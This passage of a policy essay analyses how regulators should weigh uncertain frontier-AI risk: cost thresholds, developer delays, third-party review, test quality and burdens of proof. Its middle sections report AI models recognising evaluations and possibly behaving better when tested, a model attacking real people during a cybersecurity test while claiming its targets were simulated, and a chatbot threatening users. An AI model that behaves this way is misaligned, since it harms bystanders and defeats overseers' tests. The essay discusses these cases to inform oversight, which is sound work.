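Disclosure remains justified under most of these changes, but the pause can easily stop being justified. A tenfold error in e matters exactly as much as a tenfold error in L, though people argue far more about the size of the catastrophe than about whether a given rule would prevent it. Disclosure prevents nothing unless somebody reads the documents and acts on them, and a pause prevents little if the developer does no safety work in the meantime.

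These thresholds compare each measure with doing nothing. If the regulator could impose either one, the pause would be better than disclosure only if the chance of harm were above 13.3%, because it would cost $19.95 billion more and prevent another $150 billion of loss if the harm occurred. A regulator who compared the pause only with inaction would choose it too often.

### What intervention costs

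K includes what developers spend on compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) collect figures from other fields in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. One study found that an average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. Both figures, like ICLE's for state privacy laws, cover firms of every kind, so they are a poor guide to the cost of frontier AI rules.

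Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because it has few operators and its regulators worry about rare disasters. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality requirements raise the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete by 23% and of its steel by 41%. Similar premiums would add $460 million to $820 million to a $2 billion training run. That is roughly ten times the cost of the disclosure duty above, and rules about how to build a product tend to cost much more than rules about paperwork.

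O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, expect compliance to become cheaper as AI takes over some of the work, such as running evaluations and compiling reports. They suggest laws that take effect only once AI can bring the cost of compliance below a set level. This would protect developers from expensive rules, but the danger a law is meant to address might arrive before the law takes effect.

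The chilling effect is harder to estimate. Gans cites a 2022 study in which Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a rise in liability risk. Around 1990 a jaw implant failed in many patients and its manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Suppliers earned little from implants, and several stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after the lawsuits, to separate the effect of liability from trends that affected all devices.

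The study shows that a legal threat to one group of firms can reduce innovation by another. It does not show how much patients lost, because a patent count gives trivial and valuable inventions equal weight, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been unsafe. Frontier developers would be slower to withdraw than DuPont was, because AI models are their main business. A closer parallel would be a supplier of data or computing power that finds AI customers too risky to keep.

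### Anthropic's six-week delay

A decision by Anthropic in late 2026 gives some idea of what a developer loses and gains by delaying a model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a further loss: Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on making its models more capable.

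The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continued.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer wait to postpone it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more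 capable than any human, by about four months. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

If a delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities, it probably barely postpones useful ones too. K and e are then both small, and the threshold could be high or low because it depends on their ratio. Days of postponement are also an incomplete measure of e. If Anthropic's extra security work stops somebody from stealing the weights, the delay could prevent a great deal of harm even though equally capable models arrive on schedule.

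How much a pause hurts Anthropic depends on its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Michael Parekh's newsletter, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% early on the day of the announcement, though investors may have been reacting to something else in it.

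When a company falls behind a rival, society loses less than the company does. Customers hardly suffer if they can buy an equally good model elsewhere, but the public is not much safer if the rival is no more careful. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, describes both companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. A rule that bound every American developer would keep them from overtaking one another, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

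Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

If Lifland is right, a long pause could have a lower threshold than a short one. If ten weeks cost $20 billion and prevent only 1% of a $10 trillion loss, because researchers solve nothing important in that time, the threshold is 20%. Five years at the same rate cost $520 billion, but if they prevent 60% of the loss, the threshold is about 9%. Cautious regulators often prefer to start with small measures, which is sensible only if those measures achieve something.

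### What a missed danger costs

The other input is L, the size of the loss, and the law gives only a lower limit for it. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A $1 billion loss is far too small to justify much intervention on its own. If a disclosure duty costs $50 million and prevents 5% of such a loss, it breaks even only if the loss is certain. The duty therefore makes sense only if legislators expect several incidents of this size or fear much larger ones.

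Past disasters suggest how widely the harm could vary. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a global malware attack in 2017, at about $10 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the US about $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost. If an AI disaster resembled NotPetya, the pause in the example above would never be worthwhile. If it resembled COVID-19, the threshold would be about 0.6%.

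AI developers expect more than one kind of harm. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model skilled at finding security flaws, had shown that AI could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. A regulator could reasonably use a different L for each, and a measure that works against hackers may do nothing about pathogens.

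Estimates of the probability vary even more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, with no date specified. Today's models are far more capable than those available at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, but also that many people remain sceptical.

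None of these figures can be used as p in the formula, because p has to cover the developers that the measure affects, over the same period as K. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 3% chance is about 0.04% a year. A disclosure duty that costs $50 million a year needs a yearly probability above 0.1% to be worth its cost if the loss is $1 trillion. The 3% figure is not by itself a reason to oppose the duty, because extinction would be much worse than a $1 trillion loss and many smaller disasters are more likely than extinction.

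Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per hour of flying. For UK nuclear plants, a yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the decision again depends on K.

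Aviation and nuclear engineers can estimate how likely an accident is from decades of records and tests of individual parts. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to rely on directly. They recommend that companies mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds. They also warn that a strict numerical limit on risk would reward developers for producing low estimates.

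### When the possible loss is enormous

US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, human extinction, with eight billion deaths, would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion. A loss that large lowers the threshold for the pause from 10% to one in a million, and the threshold for disclosure to one in a hundred million. Hardly anyone can rule out probabilities that small, so the formula would justify almost any measure that might help.

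Taleb, Read and colleagues (*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, 2014) treat ruin, a total loss with no recovery, as infinitely bad because the harm continues forever. Any probability of ruin above zero is then an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset. They also point out that small risks accumulate. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of ruin.

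"The Precautionary Principle", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, limits its argument to harm that is irreversible and could spread through a whole system, and leaves other risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. How a risk should be handled therefore depends on which group it belongs to. The paper puts genetically modified crops in the first group and recommends severe limits on them, but treats the potential harm from nuclear power as comparatively limited. Most scientific bodies that have reviewed the evidence consider approved genetically modified crops as safe to eat as conventional ones. Their view does not settle the ecological worries, but it shows how much harm a mistake in classifying a risk could do.

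An infinite loss also makes the formula useless for choosing between measures. Disclosure and a permanent ban both have a threshold of zero, whatever they cost. The same reasoning can support opposite policies, because either a pause or helping the most careful developer stay ahead might prevent extinction.

Critics of such reasoning reply that losses are finite. The harm from extinction is infinite only if humanity would otherwise have lasted forever and every future year counts in full. If humanity already faces a 0.1% chance of dying out each year from other causes, its expected future is about 1,000 years. Treating the loss as finite makes it possible to rank measures again, but it barely raises the thresholds, as the $100 quadrillion example shows.

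Intervention can create risks of its own. Expensive safety rules for nuclear power, for example, can lead utilities to burn more coal, which pollutes the air. The e in the formula should therefore be the reduction in risk after subtracting any increase elsewhere. Suppose the pause reduces the expected loss from American developers by 20% of L, but allows a less careful foreign developer to take the lead, which adds 15%. The net e is 5%, and with a $1 trillion loss the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. If the foreign developer adds 25%, the pause increases the expected loss, and no probability of harm can justify it.

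A larger loss L does not justify a measure that adds more risk than it removes, because L multiplies both. When the possible loss is extreme, the cost of intervention K hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the measure makes catastrophe less likely overall. Whether a pause would do so is the main factual disagreement between people who want one and people who fear that a less careful country would then build advanced AI first.

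Some philosophers would also set a limit below which decision-makers may ignore a probability. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But if the limit applies to each decision separately, small risks can add up to a large one. If each of 1,000 model releases carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, a regulator could ignore every one of them and so accept a total risk of about 1%. The limit would have to apply to the whole policy. It would also be no argument against anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% or 5%, since those probabilities are far above it.

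### A tolerance that varies with the disease

Medicine shows how the error rate a regulator should tolerate can change with the stakes. Montazerhodjat and Lo studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that the best cap on the chance of approving a useless drug varies widely between diseases. They noted that the usual cap of 2.5% came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Wrongly rejecting a batch of good components does much less harm than wrongly rejecting a drug for a fatal disease.

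They calculated the best cap for 25 of the leading causes of death in the US. For each disease, they estimated how much harm patients suffer if a useless drug with side effects is approved, and how much if an effective drug is rejected. They also counted the patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. They then chose the trial's size and the strength of evidence needed for approval together, to minimize the expected harm to patients.

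In the version published in 2019, with Leah Isakov as a co-author, Montazerhodjat and Lo changed their two extreme results only slightly, to 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Between those extremes, their earlier working paper gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease. (These caps are not break-even probabilities, which are about how likely it is that a drug does not work in the first place.)

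The method also works in reverse. If we assume the 2.5% cap is ideal, we can calculate how much worse the FDA must consider one mistake than the other. The same calculation would be useful for AI because it would let others question the assumptions behind a policy. For example, a legislator who supports a $20 billion pause that prevents 20% of a $1 trillion loss must believe the chance of that loss is above 10%.

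Patients with pancreatic cancer would bear most of the extra risk of a looser standard and also get most of the benefit. Frontier AI can also harm third parties, so its regulator would have to weigh the interests of different groups as well as the size of the stakes.

Regulators may also have their own reasons to be strict. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA suffers more from approving a bad drug than from rejecting a good one, because the victims of a bad drug appear in newspapers while people who die for lack of a good one go unnoticed, in an "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator could face the same pressure after a visible disaster. Before such a disaster, though, it may hear mostly from the companies it delays.

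The FDA has become more open to Bayesian statistics, which combine new evidence with earlier beliefs and would suit Montazerhodjat and Lo's approach. Its draft guidance explains how drug companies can use these methods to show that a drug is safe and effective. But according to *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first approach the guidance proposes is still to calibrate trials to a type I error rate, the chance of approving a drug that does not work.

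## Who should bear the doubt when a developer's safety is uncertain?

A drug regulator can argue about the right error rate because it knows how to interpret the results of clinical trials. A regulator of frontier AI has four main kinds of evidence, and the developer produces or controls most of it. A safety framework sets out what the developer promises to do. Test results show how a model behaved on particular tasks. In a risk report, the developer uses those results and its own precautions to argue that the danger is acceptable. An outside review checks that argument, usually with whatever access the developer grants.

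Risk reports are new, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for later obligations. They called the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led towards a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The argument about misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines claims about what the models can do, how likely they are to behave badly, and whether the company would stop them.

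### What outside reviewers can establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training.

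They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for the agreement matters to a regulator because a model that cannot do serious harm is safe for now, whatever its inclinations, but its successor may be more capable. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report, warning that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A finding of low risk that depends on limited capabilities therefore has to be renewed with each model.

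Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the public might never hear of a review that the company vetoed.

The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced near-employee access for six METR staff. They can use almost the same internal tools as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

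Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as became clear in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

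Better access does not guarantee agreement. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

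Other developers have also allowed outside review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. The same kind of review can therefore work at several companies, although a regulator may worry most about those that don't take part.

More basically, reviewers have few precise claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean the model is well behaved, or that training has taught it to do well on benchmarks. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test as described without knowing whether the test measures the danger.

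### When a model suspects a test

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

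A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that inspect a model's internal states to look for cases where the suspicion affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked test awareness to a concrete choice or action in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But the company said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

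If models behave better when they suspect a test, a good result is much weaker evidence that they are safe. Suppose that 10% of models are harmful, and that safe models pass a test 99% of the time and harmful ones 40% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10% to about 4%. If harmful models learn to recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. A failure still raises the chance to about 53%, compared with 87% when harmful models passed 40% of the time.

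*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust one excuse a developer might make for a failure, that the model knew nobody real was at risk. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the episode in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

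Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. When a model suspects a test, a regulator that follows this advice would discount good results more than bad ones.

### What a weak test can tell a regulator

Kaivanto's paper on the precautionary principle uses signal detection theory to show how the quality of a test should affect the decision. The theory is a branch of statistics that grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft.

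Suppose a regulator gives each developer a risk score based on all the available tests. The scores of safe developers form a bell curve, and those of harmful developers form another with the same spread but a higher average. The discriminability of the tests, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the score can't distinguish harmful developers from safe ones. If d′ is 1, a randomly chosen harmful developer scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 76% of the time, and if d′ is 2, about 92% of the time.

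The regulator should intervene when

P(score | harmful) / P(score | safe) > (P(safe) / P(harmful)) × (C(FP) / C(FN)).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a harmful developer is to get this score than a safe one. The right side contains the starting odds and the costs of the two errors. This is the odds rule that Salop uses for antitrust. Kaivanto adds a way to calculate how many errors of each kind the rule will produce.

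Take a regulator that starts with a 10% chance of harm and thinks a false negative costs four times as much as a false positive. The required ratio is (0.9 / 0.1) × (1 / 4), or 2.25. The matching cut-off score, in standard deviations above the average for safe developers, is

x* = ln(2.25) / d′ + d′ / 2.

If d′ is 1, the cut-off is 0.81 + 0.5, or 1.31. About 38% of harmful developers and 9.5% of safe ones score above it. The table shows how the results change with the quality of the tests and the harm done by a missed danger.

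| Quality of the tests | A miss costs 4 times as much | A miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0.5 | Catches 8.5% of harmful developers, flags 3% of safe ones | Catches 97%, flags 91% |
| d′ = 1 | Catches 38%, flags 9.5% | Catches 90%, flags 62% |
| d′ = 2 | Catches 72%, flags 8% | Catches 92%, flags 27% |

With the weakest tests, the best policy is close to never intervening if a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, and close to always intervening if it is twenty times as bad, so a developer's score hardly matters in either case. If 100 of 1,000 developers are harmful, and a false positive counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of 4, never intervening leads to a total loss of 400 units. The best use of the weakest tests reduces that to about 394, while tests with a d′ of 2 reduce it to about 182.

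Two regulators who disagree about the costs of errors will act in nearly opposite ways if their tests are poor. Better tests bring their decisions closer together without changing either one's values. Kaivanto concludes that people who do not trust the science treat d′ (how well the tests tell safe from unsafe) as zero and decide according to their own view of the costs, which splits society into one group that wants AI development stopped and another that wants it unrestricted.

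Tests must be more accurate when harmful developers are rare. If only 1% of developers are harmful and a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, the required ratio rises to 24.75. A test with a d′ of 1 then catches about 0.3% of harmful developers, because the regulator can almost never be sure enough to act. The required ratio would return to 2.25 only if a miss were 44 times as bad as a false positive.

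Nobody knows what d′ is for today's safety tests. There have been too few serious failures to measure it by comparing the scores of developers later found to be safe with those of developers later found to be unsafe. Researchers could instead train models with deliberate flaws and count how many the tests catch, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

Kaivanto adds that it is impossible to list all the error costs of a general-purpose model because people can use it in so many ways, and that interest groups would dispute any numbers a regulator chose. The calculation is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for setting the cut-off.

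### Turning doubt into a legal rule

Laws usually set burdens and standards of proof rather than telling a decision-maker to calculate a likelihood ratio, but the effect can be the same. If a regulator must prove harm to a standard of 75%, it can act only when the chance of harm is above 75%. If the developer must prove safety to the same standard, the regulator can act whenever the chance of harm is above 25%.

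| What the law requires | The regulator may act if the chance of harm is |
|---|---|
| The regulator proves harm beyond reasonable doubt | Above about 99% |
| The regulator proves that harm is more likely than not | Above 50% |
| The developer proves that safety is more likely than not | 50% or higher |
| The developer proves safety to a standard of 90% | Above 10% |
| The developer proves that no harm will occur | Above zero |

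When both sides have produced all their evidence and the standard is "more likely than not", moving the burden to the developer changes the result only in an exact tie. A higher standard of proof makes a much larger difference. If a missed danger is four times as harmful as a false positive, the break-even probability of danger is 20%, so the developer should have to prove safety to a standard of 80%. If it is twenty times as harmful, the standard should be about 95%.

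Versions of the precautionary principle differ on who should bear the doubt. Kaivanto contrasts the 1992 Rio Declaration with a 1998 statement by environmental scientists and activists. The Rio Declaration says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it doesn't specify who has to prove what. The 1998 statement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A stricter version prohibits an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. No existing test could show that for a frontier model, so in practice this version would ban frontier models.

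Some advocates of innovation want the reverse, a rule that allows any new technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. When tests are weak, such a case would be as hard to make as a proof of safety, so whichever side had the burden would usually lose.

METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR did not conclude that the risk was high. The review would not have been enough to let a regulator act if the regulator had to prove danger, but it could have kept Anthropic's models off the market if Anthropic had to prove safety.

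Presumptions are a compromise between these rules. They let one side prove a simple fact instead of a difficult one, and the other side can then try to rebut the conclusion. The AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk from the amount of computing power used in training. In *Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit similarly let the government rely on an inference about causation because Microsoft's conduct had made direct proof impossible.

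The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, uses presumptions to help people who sue over defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the victim shows that this is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The directive compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company such as Hugging Face after a break-in.

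A presumption causes the fewest false positives when it is triggered by something the developer can easily fix. Suppose a regulator presumes that a developer's agents are unsafe if the developer keeps no record of what the agents do. A careful developer can avoid the presumption by keeping records, which it probably needs anyway. If the presumption is instead based on a model's size, which even a careful developer can't easily change, the opportunity to rebut it matters more.

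### What should a regulator infer from silence?

Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means they assume that missing evidence would have hurt the side that failed to produce it. When Epic Games sued Google over Google's app store, the judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages, and told the jury in 2023 that it could assume the messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic. US federal courts allow this inference for lost electronic records only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of them, because companies also lose records by accident.

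The new EU directive is stricter. If a manufacturer does not disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, whatever the manufacturer's motive.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why drawing inferences from silence can lead people to disclose what they know. Suppose five developers know that their chances of causing serious harm are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and each can prove its own figure. If the regulator assumes that every silent developer poses the average risk of 6%, the two safest gain by disclosing. The average among the other three is then 8%, so the 6% developer discloses too. The 8% developer does the same for the same reason, and only the most dangerous developer has nothing to gain from disclosing.

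This works only if developers have the evidence, can prove it is genuine, and lose nothing else by revealing it. The last condition did not hold for Anthropic's redactions. If the company was right that the information would speed up its competitors, publishing it could have increased the danger METR was trying to assess. A regulator that treated every redaction as an admission would penalise a developer for keeping dangerous information private.

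The objection is much weaker when a developer refuses to show the evidence to an authority that will keep it confidential. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a formal request for information or refusing access to a model. The Commission can punish the refusal without assuming anything about what the evidence contains, which avoids one source of false positives. But the regulator may still not learn what the evidence contains, and a developer with something serious to hide may prefer to pay the fine.

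Neither approach affects a developer that never looked for problems, and penalties for reported incidents don't either. A regulator can deal with this by requiring certain tests.

### Approval before release

Approval regulation requires tests and lets the regulator refuse approval, so the developer bears the doubt from the start. Carpenter and Ezell argue that each power strengthens the other. The company does more testing because the regulator sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself. A drug company also makes most of its profit from new products, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge the next one.

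The US adopted this system for medicines after a disaster. In 1937 a drug company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. As *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

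At first a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, so an official who ran out of time had in effect approved it. Congress changed the default in 1962, after another disaster, involving the sedative thalidomide. The company must now show that the drug is safe and that it works, and unresolved doubt about either keeps the drug off the market until the FDA approves it.

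Carpenter and Ezell identify several reasons why this system suits medicines better than frontier AI.

| What approval depends on | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | An approved molecule stays the same | Developers and customers can modify a model or connect it to new tools |
| Known kinds of harm | Doctors know how to measure liver or heart damage | The worst harms may be ones that nobody has imagined |
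| Tests that others can see | Hospitals and outside scientists take part in trials | A developer can test in private and record little |
| Little danger before sale | An abandoned drug sits on a shelf | A thief can copy a model before its release |
| Control of unapproved products | Insurers and doctors steer patients to approved drugs | Developers can work in countries with weaker rules |

They consider enforcement and the lack of measurable risks the greatest obstacles. The lack of measurable risks is partly a statistical problem. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This inference works because the trial patients resemble the patients who will take the drug later.

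If a model completes a million test tasks without a disaster, and the tests resemble real use, its disaster rate is probably below about 3 in a million. Over a billion tasks, that rate would still allow up to about 3,000 disasters. The estimate is also unreliable if the model can detect that it is being tested.

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. An AI regulator that approved models on the promise of follow-up work would have to check that developers did the work.

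*Certified Safe* bases its design on aviation instead. Under its scheme, a developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power must get permission before training a model. It has to predict how the model's abilities will develop and show that its security measures are in place. While training goes on under supervision, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer proposes an experiment for each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model is approved, the regulator issues a document stating how people may use it and what precautions must continue.

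Starting the process before training addresses the risk of theft, which a check at release would come too late to prevent. The scheme also sets the requirements before the final results are in, so neither side can easily adjust the standard to fit the results. But the requirements have to be specific, complete and testable, which is one of the main challenges listed in the proposal. Two other problems it identifies are that a threshold based on computing power may cover harmless models, and that a developer could evade the process by using an uncertified model internally.

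The proposal supports its choice of model by citing the safety record of US commercial aviation, which it puts at only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 on more than ten million flights a year. That figure omits two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, which the US aviation authority had certified, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the authority about the plane's flight-control software. Even a well-established approval system can therefore fail when it depends on what the manufacturer chooses to reveal.

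Approval regulation depends on how well its tests distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. With a d′ of 0.5, an authority that weighed the errors correctly would refuse almost every model or approve almost every model, depending on how harmful it judged each kind of error to be. Refusing almost every model would amount to a ban. If it approved almost all of them, developers would pay for a long process that stopped almost nothing, and the public might trust the approved models more than it should.

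Carpenter and Ezell do not rule the idea out. The FDA's methods took most of a century to develop, and the 1906 law that began the process gave the agency no power to stop a drug before sale. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and reporting. Large training runs need so much computing power that data centres could help to detect unregistered ones. They concede that the most severe harms could come first and be hard to recover from, which is the main weakness of this gradual approach.

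### How much evidence is too much to ask?

Many opponents of early AI laws say they simply want better evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased towards finding little harm.

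Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to publish. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users when it was released in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on a harm that has never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record.

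Casper and colleagues also see a familiar tactic in calls for more evidence before the government acts. They print three such statements, made by a doctor to Congress in 1965 about tobacco, a physicist in 1990 about climate change, and members of Congress in 2024 about SB 1047. The statements are hard to tell apart. This shows that industries can use such arguments to delay necessary rules, but people would make much the same arguments about a danger that turned out to be imaginary.

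Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to document their tests. A lack of evidence may be a reason to hold back from substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. It would be circular to wait for proof before requiring the disclosure that could provide it.

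The strongest reply is that officials could abuse the power to act on suspicion. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" of extreme AI risk. If nobody can say whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%, an official who needs only a plausible suspicion can choose whichever figure justifies the decision. The official could also use the power to protect a favoured company or punish one that has criticised the government. The developer could not disprove the suspicion, and a court would have little to review.

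Officials with broad discretion have made memorable mistakes. In 1980 Massachusetts regulators could block share offerings they considered unfair to investors, and they barred residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering because they thought it too risky. Such officials also blocked offerings that would have lost investors money, but people rarely remember those decisions. One famous case, chosen with hindsight, is therefore weak evidence of how often the officials were wrong.

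Bans carry a much greater risk of arbitrary decisions than duties to test and report. A reporting duty that applies to every large developer gives an official little chance to single one out, although an unfriendly government could still harass a company with repeated demands for documents. Written reasons, time limits and quick access to a court would reduce that risk, and they would matter even more for an order that stopped a release.

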